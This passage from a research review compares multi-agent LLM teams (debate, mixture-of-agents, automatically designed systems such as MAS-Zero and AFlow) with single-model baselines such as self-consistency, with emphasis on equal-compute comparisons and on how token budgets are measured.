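Both groups tried mixing models, since copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Wang and colleagues put GPT-3.5 and two Google models, Gemini Pro and Bard, into the same discussions. With a worked example, the two mixed teams averaged 78.4% and 78.7%, while Gemini Pro alone averaged 78.6%. Without an example, the mixed teams led Gemini Pro by about two points. The weaker models improved from round to round as they read Gemini Pro's answers, but this is of little help to someone who can use Gemini Pro directly.

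Zhang and colleagues let each agent in a debate draw its model at random from a pool. They report that this improved every debate method, and they recommend it as the best direction for the field, but they measured the gain against the average of the two models' separate results. The best mixed debate averaged about 76.7% over the nine benchmarks, slightly below the 77.0% that GPT-4o-mini, the better of the two models, averaged alone with chain-of-thought.

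### Six automatically designed teams

Debate is an old and simple design, and a better-designed team might do better. Jwalapuram and colleagues tested this in 2026 with six systems that design teams automatically. Four of them are AFlow, MaAS, MAS-Orchestra and ADAS (the system from *Automated Design of Agentic Systems*). The other two, DyLAN and MAS-Zero, need no scored examples. DyLAN starts with one general assistant and three experts, and has a model rank them so only the most useful continue. MAS-Zero first answers the question with four standard methods, including chain-of-thought and debate. A meta-agent then designs new teams for five rounds, and a verifier picks one of the resulting answers.

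The baseline was self-consistency with five samples. The four tests were GPQA Diamond, HLE-Maths, SWE-Bench Lite and BrowseComp-Plus, each with between 166 and 268 test questions. HLE-Maths contains the maths problems from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of graduate-level questions. SWE-Bench Lite requires repairs to real software, and BrowseComp-Plus has questions that require searching a fixed collection of over 100,000 documents. The table gives the results with GPT-5, averaged over three runs for most entries. The last column is the sum of the researchers' listed costs for the four tests, including the cost of searching for a design.

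| System | GPQA Diamond (%) | HLE-Maths (%) | SWE-Bench Lite (%) | BrowseComp-Plus (%) | Total cost ($) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought | 87.1 | 29.9 | 43.9 | 83.3 | 68 |
| Self-consistency | 87.4 | 33.9 | 57.1 | 83.9 | 516 |
| DyLAN | 82.3 | 35.5 | 56.0 | 76.2 | 426 |
| MAS-Zero | 86.8 | 38.2 | 45.5 | 71.6 | 4,294 |
| AFlow | 84.1 | 32.7 | 39.1 | 75.8 | 2,247 |
| MaAS | 87.0 | 35.3 | 32.7 | 81.6 | 481 |
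| ADAS | 85.2 | 34.6 | 27.2 | 67.6 | 2,454 |
| MAS-Orchestra | 85.5 | 37.6 | 41.8 | 77.9 | 360 |

On three of the four tests, no team beat self-consistency with GPT-5. On BrowseComp-Plus, the test that should suit a team best, no team beat it with any of the four models. Teams of GPT-4o agents did not match GPT-5, and using a better model improved results far more than organizing a weaker one into a team.

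Jwalapuram and colleagues summarise the extra cost as up to ten times that of self-consistency, but it varied between frameworks. DyLAN, MaAS and MAS-Orchestra cost about the same as self-consistency or less, although MAS-Orchestra used an orchestrator its developers had already trained. AFlow and ADAS cost four to five times as much in total, and MAS-Zero eight times as much. On BrowseComp-Plus alone, MAS-Zero cost 20 times as much as self-consistency and scored 12 points lower.

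Hard maths was the exception. With GPT-5, MAS-Zero beat self-consistency on HLE-Maths by 4.3 points, or about seven of the 168 problems, at 11 times the cost. MAS-Orchestra beat it by 3.7 points and cost about a quarter more. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, MaAS scored 34.5% against 26.2% for self-consistency. The costs were almost the same, though the researchers could afford only one run. GPT-4o alone solved about eight problems, and no team of GPT-4o agents solved more. Jwalapuram and colleagues conclude that a model needs a certain level of ability before coordination can help. The GPT-5 leads are only slightly larger than one standard error, so the pattern across models is more convincing than any single gap.

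The teams also did better on GPQA Diamond than the headline suggests. DyLAN beat self-consistency by seven questions with both GPT-OSS-120B (75.7% to 71.5%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (87.4% to 83.1%), and it cost less both times. The researchers list the best score they observed for each single-model baseline, which tilts the comparison slightly towards the single model. A fair reading of the standard tests is that teams rarely won, and never by much.

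### Agents with nothing to add

Jwalapuram and colleagues then found that DyLAN's agents all agreed immediately on about 70% of questions with GPT-4o and over 90% with GPT-5. A team of a theoretical physicist, a molecular chemist, a cellular biologist and an assistant scored 53.4% on GPQA Diamond, while a team of identical assistants scored 54.4%. The difference is less than two questions, so the expert roles probably had no effect. This fits the earlier experiments in which personas rarely improved factual accuracy.

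MAS-Zero's verifier favored the first answer on its list. With GPT-4o, it chose that answer, which came from plain chain-of-thought prompting, more than 45% of the time. It chose answers from the later rounds of redesign less than 15% of the time, although those rounds made the system expensive.

The search-based systems often produced a form of self-consistency. Of the 14 final AFlow workflows examined, seven ran one prompt three times and combined the results, and four of those seven scored below the self-consistency baseline. ADAS tended to find its best design early in the search, and its later designs were worse. On GPQA Diamond, the designs that included a vote over samples scored about 1.3 points above the average design, and more specialised forms of coordination added almost nothing.

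The MaAS controller is meant to match the team of agents to the question, but it used a single direct call for 74% of its steps on BrowseComp-Plus. On GPQA Diamond it spread its choices almost evenly over the available methods, possibly because GPT-5 answers so well with any of them that the controller gets no signal about which is better. MAS-Orchestra almost always chose debate or reflection and almost never plain chain-of-thought. It used debate more often on GPQA Diamond than on the harder HLE-Maths.

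### A task designed for a team

These tests could be unfair to teams if the questions could not be split into parts. Jwalapuram and colleagues therefore wrote 588 problems that should be easy for a team to divide. Each gives 30 days of share prices for several companies and a list of trades by two to six investors. In a typical problem, every investor has sold shares in the same company without yet having bought them. The model must work out on which dates each investor could have bought the shares and still made an overall profit of, say, 1%, and name the investor with the earliest such date.

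A team that the researchers designed by hand solves it as follows:

1. One agent turns the problem into a structured list of investors, profit targets and the rule for choosing a winner.
2. For each investor, an extraction agent finds the relevant trades and prices in the tables.
3. A calculation agent reads only those extracts and works out the investor's profit so far and the price needed to reach the target.
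4. A Python program runs steps 2 and 3 for all investors at once, then compares the resulting dates and picks the winner.

With GPT-5, this team solved 96.5% of the problems and cost 16% more than self-consistency, which solved 57.0%. With GPT-OSS-120B, the team solved 36.1% and self-consistency solved 26.1%, and the team was much cheaper. GPT-4o gained nothing because it kept making errors in the lookups and arithmetic. The best automatically designed team, MAS-Orchestra with GPT-5, scored 63.0%.

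The gain of almost 40 points is by far the largest in these tests, and it shows that a team can be worth building. It is consistent with Kim and colleagues' finding that teams gain most on work that agents can do in parallel. But the hand-designed team had three things the single model lacked: a human expert's breakdown of the problem, a separate short context for each investor, and a program that made the final comparison without error. The test does not show how much each contributed to the gain.

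A single model could also follow the expert's breakdown, though nobody has tested this on the share-price problems. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow*, which proved that one model can simulate certain teams, includes a similar experiment. GPT-4o mini ran a whole automatically designed workflow within one conversation. It solved 93.3% of GSM8K problems, compared with 87.1% for chain-of-thought and 92.6% for self-consistency. On HotpotQA, which is scored by word overlap with the reference answer, it scored 73.5, compared with 71.2 for chain-of-thought and 67.3 for self-consistency. These results suggest that a good plan can help even without several agents, and that following one may be a better use of extra calls than voting when the wording of answers varies.

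### One agent with tools

The single models discussed so far mostly wrote text. A model that can run code or search is a stronger baseline, and Fu, Fang and colleagues (2026) used one in *Do More Agents Help?* Their single agent, Core, can run Python and works in a loop of up to 15 steps. They rebuilt six published multi-agent designs on the same software, with the same tools and scoring, and ran everything three times with GPT-4.1 on ten benchmarks with 3,302 questions in total. The table shows the scores on five benchmarks, the score over all ten, and the average number of tokens per question.

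| System | BIG-Bench Hard (%) | MMLU-Pro (%) | HotpotQA (%) | GSM8K (%) | AIME 2025 (%) | All ten (%) | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 78.3 | 86.3 | 63.1 | 94.2 | 48.9 | 76.7 | 23,700 |
| EvoAgent | 94.6 | 85.8 | 69.8 | 94.0 | 36.7 | 79.7 | 30,000 |
| ChatEval | 73.6 | 70.8 | 59.7 | 85.3 | 4.4 | 74.9 | 103,000 |
| Debate | 70.3 | 79.2 | 66.7 | 93.4 | 27.8 | 74.7 | 33,000 |
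| Jarvis | 53.0 | 76.7 | 64.4 | 88.8 | 25.6 | 69.3 | 8,700 |
| CAMEL | 60.3 | 60.5 | 55.4 | 85.5 | 26.7 | 68.6 | 7,700 |
| AutoGen | 66.8 | 70.2 | 58.8 | 87.4 | 17.8 | 67.9 | 11,600 |

EvoAgent beat the single agent in all three runs, by about three points. The other five frameworks trailed the single agent by 1.7 to 8.8 points. EvoAgent's lead is about 101 questions, 65 of them from BIG-Bench Hard. Without that benchmark, the lead would be about 1.2 points. The BIG-Bench Hard result may reflect a real advantage on logic and language puzzles, and EvoAgent also gained seven points on HotpotQA and four on a reading test. On the 30 competition problems of AIME, every framework did worse than the single agent.

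Some designs did much better than the single agent on particular tasks. ChatEval scored 85.3% on a test of following detailed instructions, such as keeping to a set format, while the single agent scored 63.1%. Debate gained almost ten points on a set of short programming tasks. These gains don't show in an average over ten benchmarks, but benefiting from them requires knowing in advance which design fits which task.

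Fu and colleagues also compared the first expert's answer in ChatEval with the team's final answer on 371 GSM8K problems from one run. The discussion turned six wrong answers into right ones and 36 right answers into wrong ones. Huang and colleagues had found the same pattern when a single model revised its own answers. In at least one ChatEval case, the right answer was still in the agents' replies and was lost only in the system's final output.

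A separate test used GAIA, a set of 165 tasks that require searching, reading files and using tools. Jarvis, in which a controller plans the task and hands the parts to executors, scored 46.7% and the single agent 37.6%, although Jarvis had been well behind on the ten benchmarks. EvoAgent scored 36.4%, so its earlier advantage did not carry over. These are single runs, and Jarvis's lead is 15 tasks, or less than two standard errors assuming the two scores are independent. In a repeat with Qwen3-32B, all six teams scored below the single agent.

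Another test used a workflow in Claude Code, a commercial tool that can create agents as it goes, with GPT-4.1 as the model. The workflow scored 66.7% and used about a ninth as many tokens as the single agent. But it ran on different software with different limits, so the result is stronger evidence about the effect of the surrounding software than about the effect of the number of agents.

### AutoAgents on newer benchmarks

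Those tests did not include AutoAgents, but Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *EvoMAS*, used it as a baseline for their system, which evolves teams by changing their prompts, models and connections. They had a reason to want EvoMAS to look good, but the relevant comparison here is between AutoAgents and a single agent, neither of which they invented. The table shows accuracy on BIG-Bench Extra Hard.

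| Method | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (%) | Qwen3-235B (%) | Qwen3-Coder-480B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One direct call | 20.3 | 15.1 | 11.4 |
| Single agent that can run code | 33.2 | 37.8 | 27.4 |
| Majority vote | 36.4 | 44.3 | 32.2 |
| AutoAgents | 23.8 | 30.2 | 23.4 |

AutoAgents beat the direct call with all three models, by as much as 15 points with Qwen3-235B. But it lost to the single agent with all three, by 4 to 9 points, and to the majority vote by more. The 2023 tests also compared against a direct call, and Chen and colleagues reported a gain.

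AutoAgents matched or slightly beat the single agent on WorkBench, a set of office tasks such as handling emails and calendars. It scored 40.4% against 40.1% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 37.8% against 35.6% with Qwen3-235B. It did very badly at repairing software, resolving 8.7% of the issues in SWE-Bench Verified with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while the single agent resolved 33.6%. This is not very surprising, since its plans, expert roles and closing Language Expert were designed for questions and open-ended writing. BIG-Bench Extra Hard, which includes logic puzzles and other reasoning questions, is closer to what AutoAgents was built for.

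### Reasoning and better models

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Reasoning* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a team of agents still helps once the model reasons before it answers. The study used four kinds of team and Pangu-7B, a small open-weight model whose reasoning can be switched on and off. In "reflection", one agent answers and a second criticises and rewrites the answer, much as in Self-Refine. The benchmarks included GSM-Hard, a harder version of GSM8K; ARC-Challenge, which contains school science questions; and HumanEval, which contains 164 short programming tasks.

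| Method | GSM-Hard (%) | ARC-Challenge (%) | HumanEval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model, reasoning off | 61.7 | 86.9 | 84.2 |
| Single model, reasoning on | 65.9 | 90.0 | 95.7 |
| Planner and executor, reasoning off | 63.4 | 79.4 | 92.7 |
| Debate, reasoning off | 62.1 | 90.3 | 85.4 |
| Reflection, reasoning off | 67.8 | 91.8 | 89.0 |
| Debate with opposing sides, reasoning off | 48.4 | 82.5 | 78.7 |

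With reasoning off, reflection scored about five to six points higher than the single model on all three tests. Turning on the model's reasoning gave a similar gain on GSM-Hard and ARC-Challenge and a much larger one on HumanEval. When the researchers combined reasoning with one kind of team per test, a planner and executor lowered the GSM-Hard score by 1.4 points, debate raised the ARC-Challenge score by 1.5, and reflection lowered the HumanEval score by 4.3. The gains from reasoning and from extra agents did not add together, because the model's own reasoning left little for a second agent to fix.

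The planner, a component AutoAgents also relies on, helped with programming, where there are steps to plan. It lowered the score by 7.5 points on science questions, which involve few such steps.

The teams also varied in how much they wrote. On ARC-Challenge, reflection was the most accurate team and used among the fewest tokens, while some debates ran to about 70,000 tokens on a single question. Li and colleagues found that failures were concentrated in the questions that used the most tokens, where the extra discussion did not correct the model's errors. These results all come from one small model, and stronger models may behave differently.

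In *Single-agent or Multi-agent Systems?*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) directly tested the effect of better models. They used Gemini 2.0 Flash to repeat the tests on which three framework papers had reported gains with ChatGPT.

| Team and benchmark | ChatGPT: single, team (%) | Gemini 2.0 Flash: single, team (%) | Share of errors removed: ChatGPT, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT, HumanEval | 67.0, 87.7 | 90.2, 93.2 | 63%, 31% |
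| Self-collaboration, MBPP (programming) | 52.2, 68.2 | 79.6, 80.8 | 33%, 6% |
| Debate, GSM8K | 77.0, 85.0 | 93.8, 94.6 | 35%, 13% |

Some narrowing is inevitable, because a model that already scores 94% can gain at most six points. The last column, calculated from the scores, allows for this by giving the share of errors the teams removed, and that share was still smaller for the newer model. The ChatGPT figures come from the original papers and use their baselines, so part of the drop may reflect fairer baselines in the independent tests rather than a better model.

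The team and the single model were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the questions. When Gao and colleagues moved from Gemini 1.5 Flash to Gemini 2.0 Flash, the team and the single model were both right on more questions, while the number that only the team solved hardly changed. Gao and colleagues also found cases of the information loss that theory predicts. In one maths debate, an agent reached the right answer, 55. A summariser then reported only that the solvers' results were inconsistent, and the same agent answered 28 in the next round.

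AIME was an exception, where the team consistently beat the single model. Together with the HLE-Maths results, this suggests that a team helps most on problems that a strong model still often gets wrong. The evidence is mixed, though. Fu and colleagues' single agent won easily on AIME, and Hu and colleagues report that EvoMAS kept its lead across three generations of Claude. Yang and colleagues gave a three-agent team and a single agent the same limit on calls, and found that the result on competition maths depended on the model. A team of gpt-oss-120b agents without assigned roles beat a single gpt-oss-120b, while a gemma-4 team did worse than a single gemma-4, with or without roles.

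### Unequal computation

Hardly any of these tests gave both sides the same amount of computation. This doesn't undermine the result when the multi-agent system used more and still lost. In the tests by Fu and colleagues, ChatEval used over four times as many tokens as the single agent and scored lower overall. Most of the debate methods made six model calls for each call made by chain-of-thought prompting.

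Other results are harder to interpret because the systems used different amounts of compute. CAMEL and Jarvis lost to the single agent on the ten benchmarks, but they used only about a third of its tokens, which may explain their lower scores. EvoAgent won while using 27% more tokens, and nobody tested the single agent with the same number. Equal-budget tests are also missing for MAS-Zero, which led on HLE-Maths at 11 times the cost, and for the debate team that won on AIME, which generated 11 times as many output tokens as the single model.

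*PACE* (2026) pools results from many such studies. In 358 comparisons with a single answer from one model, multi-agent teams were 3.2 points behind on average and ahead in 37% of cases. Half of these are the 180 debate comparisons by Zhang and colleagues, and weighting every study equally reduces the deficit to one point. In 360 comparisons with a single model that could sample several answers, teams were 5.1 points behind and ahead in only 24%. In the 114 comparisons that limited both sides to the same thinking tokens or iterations, teams were 1.2 points behind.

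## Experiments that give both sides the same compute

A team of agents that makes ten model calls has ten chances to reach the right answer, even if the messages between them add nothing. If the team beats a model that made one call, the gain could come from the messages or from the extra attempts alone. Tran and Kiela make this point in VentureBeat's *Are you paying an AI ‘swarm tax’?*, where they call many published comparisons "not apples-to-apples".

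*PACE* covers five studies that compared multi-agent teams with both a single answer and several sampled answers from one model. Teams beat the single answer in 123 results, but in 53 of these the lead disappeared against several sampled answers. Only about 15 of those 53 leads over the single answer had been large enough to rule out chance.

### What to hold equal

Wang, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning in Token Economies*, were among the first to base the comparison on a budget. They measure the budget in calls, total tokens or money, and prefer tokens. Voting compares better on a money budget than on a token budget, because a provider may charge only once for a prompt that it answers 20 times. *PACE* adds thinking tokens, running time and tool use to these measures. Two systems that match on one measure usually differ on the others. For example, Fu and colleagues gave all their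 systems the same step limits, but the number of calls and tokens still differed between systems.

The two sides do not always need exactly the same compute. *PACE* credits a team with a gain only if the single model had at least as much of the chosen resource. A single model that did as well with no more of that resource is enough to rule out a gain.

Matching calls also understates what debate costs, since debaters read each other's answers. If K debaters talk for T rounds, and each reads the others' answers from the previous round, the number of independent answers that use the same total tokens is

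k = K × T + (T − 1) × K × (K − 1) × r

where r is the share of a single answer's tokens that the model writes rather than reads. With three debaters, two rounds, a 400-token question and 100-token answers, r is 0.2 and k is 6 + 1.2 = 7.2. A six-sample vote would therefore have slightly too little. With five debaters and three rounds, k rises from 15 calls to 23 samples.

### An early test of debate against voting

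Wang and colleagues allowed each method up to 20 calls or 10,000 tokens per question, mostly with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Self-consistency used 20 samples, a debate among six agents over three rounds used 18 calls, and Reflexion, in which a model reflects on its failed attempts and tries again, used 19. The tests covered two sets of maths problems, university-level theorem questions, CommonsenseQA and HotpotQA. Self-consistency usually performed best, except on HotpotQA, where it did about as well as the others.

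The first six calls of the debate produce six independent answers, so up to that point debate and voting are the same. Their scores diverged when the debaters began to read each other's answers. The debaters' answers also became less varied from round to round, which suggests that the agents were settling on shared mistakes. Independent samples stayed varied, so voting over them continued to improve the score.

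One elaborate method, tree-of-thoughts, kept its advantage at equal compute when it used GPT-4. It develops several partial solutions and has the model judge which are worth continuing. On the Game of 24, it beat a vote over 100 GPT-4 samples by a wide margin, because the vote stopped improving early. With GPT-3.5 it lost to the vote, probably because the weaker model judged its own partial solutions poorly.

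### One long chain against five teams

Tran and Kiela fixed the number of thinking tokens instead. They used multi-hop questions from FRAMES and the four-hop questions in MuSiQue. The prompts contain no supporting documents, so a model has to recall the facts and link them. The researchers gave the whole budget either to a single model or to one of five teams:

- In the sequential team, a planner splits the question into ordered steps, a separate agent handles each step and passes its result on, and an aggregator gives the answer.
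- In the subtask team, a planner proposes independent subtasks and agents work on them in parallel.
- In the roles team, two solvers, a fact extractor and a skeptic all read the full question, and an aggregator combines their work.
- In the debate, two agents answer, each criticises the other's answer, and a judge chooses.
- In the ensemble, several agents answer independently and a judge picks one answer. There is no vote.

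The table shows accuracy (%) averaged over both benchmarks and four models: Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Thinking-token limit | Single model | Sequential | Subtasks | Roles | Debate | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 36.4 | 32.2 | 36.3 | 37.0 | 28.0 |
| 500 | 39.0 | 37.6 | 34.2 | 36.5 | 38.0 | 31.0 |
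| 1,000 | 41.8 | 37.9 | 36.9 | 38.1 | 38.8 | 33.3 |
| 2,000 | 42.1 | 38.9 | 38.3 | 39.8 | 40.3 | 37.2 |
| 5,000 | 42.7 | 38.6 | 39.6 | 41.7 | 42.0 | 41.1 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 38.7 | 39.9 | 42.3 | 42.0 | 42.0 |

Debate's eight-point lead at 100 tokens means little, because 100 tokens is too few for useful reasoning and Gemini 2.5 Pro did not stay within the limit. On FRAMES, it scored 36.8% as a single model with 84 reported thinking tokens and 64.9% as a debate team with 317. The two open-weight models did stay within the limit, and debate led by only about two points with them.

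At 10,000 tokens the averages are nearly level, but which method did better depended on the model. On the two open-weight models, the single model averaged 35.2% and debate 32.2%. On the two Gemini models, debate averaged 51.8% and the single model 50.1%.

The token limit is also only a maximum, so systems can use different amounts. With 10,000 tokens available on MuSiQue, Qwen3 used an average of 1,462 as a single model, 4,465 as a debate team and 6,230 as an ensemble. The single model scored 27.1%, the debate team 24.4% and the ensemble 24.5%. The single model scored highest with the fewest tokens, which is good evidence against a gain from those teams with Qwen3.

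Debate's best case was Gemini 2.5 Pro on MuSiQue, where it beat the single model at every token limit. Above 100 tokens, its lead ranged from 3.0 points (45.8% versus 42.8% at 10,000) to 5.1 points (47.0% versus 41.9% at 5,000). But Tran and Kiela also ran a single model with a longer prompt that told it to identify ambiguities and weigh at least two interpretations before answering. Against that version, debate's lead shrank to between 1.2 and 3.0 points at four of the limits and disappeared at 2,000. At the 10,000 limit, the reported number of thinking tokens was also over four times as high for debate as for the plain single model. Debate may have a real advantage here, but these runs can't separate its effect from that of the extra reasoning.

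The published confidence intervals seem too narrow to help much in judging small gaps between scores. The MuSiQue set has 1,175 questions, so a score of 41.9% should have a 95% interval of about 2.8 points on each side, but the published interval runs from 41.0% to 42.5%. Individual scores that differ by a point or two are better treated as ties.

### Where the sequential team gained and lost

The error analysis gives firmer evidence for one comparison because it shows which system answered each question correctly. At 1,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Flash and its sequential team were both right on 265 MuSiQue questions and both wrong on 714. Only the single model was right on 124, and only the team was right on 72. The difference of 52 questions is more than three standard errors. For Qwen3, the corresponding counts were 96 and 60.

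The team's reasoning mentioned about twice as many people, places and other entities as the single model's, which sometimes helped. On the 72 questions that only the team got right, its reasoning contained the correct answer 41.7% of the time, compared with 12.5% for the single model. On the 124 questions that only the single model got right, its reasoning contained the correct answer 42.7% of the time, compared with 18.6% for the team. Tran and Kiela say the team drifted away from the question in these cases. In 23 of the 124, the team found the right answer but didn't report it.

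When both were wrong, the correct answer appeared in either one's reasoning only about 3% of the time. In most failures, therefore, an aggregator had no correct answer to choose, perhaps because the model could not recall one of the linked facts.

The result held up under two further checks. Rewording the questions changed the scores by up to about three points but left the single model ahead of the sequential team. When the researchers removed the token limit and tried five Gemini models, the single model and the team scored within 0.3 points on four of them. Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 49.1% alone and 48.9% as a team, so the reason to prefer the single model there is simplicity rather than accuracy.

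### Damaged reasoning

In theory, a team can outperform a single model that uses its context poorly. To test this, Tran and Kiela had Qwen3 write up to 1,000 tokens of reasoning, damaged that text, and made the model answer from the damaged version. They left the question intact. They damaged the sequential team's reasoning in the same way.

| Damage to the reasoning | Single model (%) | Sequential team (%) |
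|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0 | 22.9 |
| 30% of tokens replaced at random | 24.3 | 21.7 |
| 50% replaced | 23.1 | 22.3 |
| 70% replaced | 20.0 | 22.5 |
| 70% masked | 22.0 | 23.1 |
| 70% deleted | 22.9 | 21.5 |
| 30 irrelevant sentences added | 25.6 | 23.3 |

The team overtook the single model only when most of the reasoning was replaced with random text or blanked out. The team's score barely changed, possibly because each agent passes a short, fresh, readable output to the next. Its largest lead was 2.5 points, or about 29 questions, which is roughly 1.5 standard errors if we treat the two scores as independent. The trend across the replacement tests is more convincing than any single result. Random replacement is also a crude stand-in for the usual problems in a long context, such as old tool output or an earlier mistake that the model keeps rereading. Irrelevant sentences are closer to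 those problems, and adding them did not put the team ahead.

### Token limits that do not hold

Google describes Gemini's thinking budget as a guide, not a hard limit, and outsiders can't check the reported token counts. With a 10,000-token budget, the reported thinking tokens for Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 1,687 per MuSiQue question, but the visible reasoning came to about 359 tokens. The visible text had already levelled off at 354 with a budget of 1,000. The reported count may still be accurate, since a provider may show only a summary of the reasoning.

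A team can produce more reasoning than a single model on the same nominal budget because each call reasons separately. With a 1,000-token budget, Gemini 2.5 Pro showed about 390 tokens of reasoning when working alone and 693 as a sequential team. Tran and Kiela match the requested budget because it is the only quantity they control. For the Gemini models, "equal" therefore means only the same requested budget, so the open-weight results are the cleaner test.

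### Many short answers against teams

Wunderlich and colleagues reached a conclusion more favourable to teams. They used 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder multiple-choice successor to MMLU, and Llama 3.1 70B, which does not have a separate reasoning mode. They tried 34 configurations with up to about 20 times the compute of one chain-of-thought answer. These were the best results:

| Method | Best configuration | Accuracy (%) |
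|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought | 1 answer | 64.3 |
| Self-consistency | 10 samples | 68.7 |
| Debate | 4 agents, 2 rounds | 70.0 |
| Mixture-of-agents | 5 proposers, 4 layers | 71.4 |

Self-refinement scored below plain chain-of-thought in every configuration, despite using more model calls. This agrees with what Huang and colleagues found about models that revise without outside feedback.

With 1,000 questions, each score has a 95% confidence interval of about ±3 points. If the methods' results correlate at 0.5 across questions, mixture-of-agents' 2.7-point lead over self-consistency is just under two standard errors, and debate's 1.3-point lead is less than one. Wunderlich and colleagues argue that the pattern matters more than any single gap, because results were similar for neighbouring configurations, on BIG-Bench Hard and with a smaller model. That is reasonable, but they tried many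 more team configurations than vote sizes, and the best of many noisy scores tends to be too high.

They also measured which questions benefit from more compute. They had the model answer each question 20 times and called it easy if more than 75% of answers were right and hard if fewer than 25% were. With 15 to 20 times the compute, accuracy rose by 2.2 points on easy questions (from 94.4% to 96.6%), 8.5 on medium ones (53.0% to 61.5%) and 9.0 on hard ones (8.4% to 17.4%). These figures average over all methods, including self-consistency, so they measure the effect of more compute, not of more agents specifically.

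Three proposers and one aggregator, four calls in total, achieved much of the gain, scoring 70.1%. Self-consistency was the best option below about three times the compute of one answer. Using a better model raised scores more than any of these methods, since no configuration of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 reached 53%. Proposer size mattered more than aggregator size. A small aggregator with large proposers scored 69.6%, while a large aggregator with small proposers scored only 52.9%.

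### Other equal-compute tests from 2025 and 2026

*PACE* includes its own experiment with Llama 3.1 8B on 250 MMLU-Pro questions, counting every token read or written. Five debaters over three rounds scored 56.7% and used about 19,600 tokens per question, while a vote over 16 samples scored 58.1% with about 14,000. The difference in accuracy is well within the margin of error, so debate gained nothing measurable from the extra tokens. Mixture-of-agents scored 50.8%, which was 7.2 points below a vote with the same number of tokens, a gap too large to be chance.

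The content of the messages seems to have contributed little to the debate's score. Replacing each incoming message with one about a different question lowered the score by only 1.7 points, to 55.0%. The debaters also all ended on the same wrong answer for 16.4% of questions, compared with 2.4% for five independent samples.

*PACE* also reports results from Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), who avoided most disputes about compute budgets by taking a vote on the five debaters' opening answers, before any debater had read the others'. The vote therefore always used less compute than the debate that followed. Over 14 combinations of model and benchmark, a single answer averaged 67.0%, the vote 74.7% and the debate 71.5%.

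Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Think More or Read More?*, limit each agent's window, so every token it spends reading leaves one less for reasoning. The room left is

room to reason = W − q − c − (n − 1) × m

where W is the window, q the question, c a small fixed overhead, n the number of agents and m the length of one agent's message. If the window is 1,000 tokens, the question and each message take 100, and we ignore the overhead, then an agent in a team of eight has 200 tokens left to reason with. An agent that reads no messages has 900.

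One study compared debate with self-consistency in 980 settings, using five open models and four reasoning tasks. Self-consistency did at least as well in 93% of them, and debate did significantly better in only 0.5%. The gap was largest with small context windows. It almost vanished with large ones, so the result is only a weak argument against debate in that case.

### Why the results differ

Tran and Kiela found that one model usually matches or beats a team, while Wunderlich and colleagues found that teams beat one model. However, they tested different single-model methods. Tran and Kiela had the model write one long chain of reasoning, without a majority vote, while Wunderlich and colleagues had it write many short chains and take a vote. Neither experiment included the other's strongest single-model method.

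The choice of models largely explains this. Qwen3 and Gemini 2.5 can use more tokens within one call, but Llama 3.1 mostly can't. When the *PACE* experiment prompted Llama 3.1 8B to think more, the model used slightly fewer tokens (1,120 against 1,172). Such a model can use extra compute only by making more calls, which leaves the question of how best to combine them. Wunderlich and colleagues list the lack of reasoning models as a limitation.

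The questions also differ. MuSiQue questions require recalled facts and list no answer options. If one copy of the model can't recall a fact, other copies often can't either, so the aggregator doesn't receive it. MMLU-Pro lists the options and includes many calculations, so an aggregator can compare several worked solutions and find the faulty step. This suggests that teams should do relatively better on the houses puzzle than on the question about Balfour's successor.

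A thinking-token budget measures compute without counting the tokens an agent reads. Wunderlich and colleagues instead estimate running time from the number of arithmetic operations and the time needed to move the model's parameters out of memory. With their formulas and hardware figures, writing a token takes about 12.5 times as long as reading one. Counting all tokens equally therefore gives reading far more weight than its running time would, which matters for a mixture-of-agents system because it reads a lot.

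Take their best system, which makes 16 calls, and suppose that the question has 300 tokens and every answer 500. The system writes 8,000 tokens and reads about 32,300. The number of single answers that would cost the same depends on the measure:

| What the budget counts | Single answers for the same cost |
|---|---|
| Tokens written | 16 |
| Estimated running time | about 20 |
| All tokens, read and written | about 50 |

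Whether a team looks efficient can therefore depend on the measure. But this difference probably does not explain the 2.7-point lead, because self-consistency had stopped improving at around ten samples and another 30 would have been unlikely to help.

Mixture-of-agents beat a vote in one of the two MMLU-Pro tests and lost badly in the other. The models differed in size, but *PACE*'s 16-sample vote with the 8B model also scored higher than any 8B configuration in the other study. The two tests used different samples of questions and different ways to extract the final answer, and Wunderlich and colleagues ran a compressed version of the model. These differences may affect scores as much as the choice between a vote and a team.

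The difference in models seems the most important of these explanations. One long chain is the sensible default when a reasoning model answers a recall question. An aggregator may add a couple of points over a vote when a model without a reasoning mode answers a hard multiple-choice question. It would be more informative to test reasoning models on MMLU-Pro with a long chain, a vote and a mixture-of-agents system, each using the same total number of tokens, than to run another comparison of either kind.

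### Budgets beyond 10,000 tokens

One objection to Tran and Kiela's experiment is that it provides little evidence about problems that need 100,000 tokens or more, where a single model has to work with a very full context. The experiment's limit was 10,000 thinking tokens, which fit easily in one call. Even with that limit, single-model prompting averaged fewer than 1,700 thinking tokens with every model tested on both benchmarks, so the larger budgets went mostly unused.

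Their runs without a token limit are a partial answer, since the sequential team still did not come out ahead. But they used the same short questions, and the researchers claim only that a single model is the best default for multi-hop reasoning when it uses its context well.

Anchan and Sen similarly object that the experiments damage the context by a chosen amount instead of letting it fill up over a long task. They have in mind cases like their ledger test, in which agents that each handled five steps beat a single agent on long ledgers. They also cite a system by Meyerson and colleagues that solved a Towers of Hanoi puzzle of over a million steps without an error by giving each step to a fresh agent and taking votes along the way. No single context could hold that much work, but a program that restarted one model with a short summary after each step would do much the same thing.

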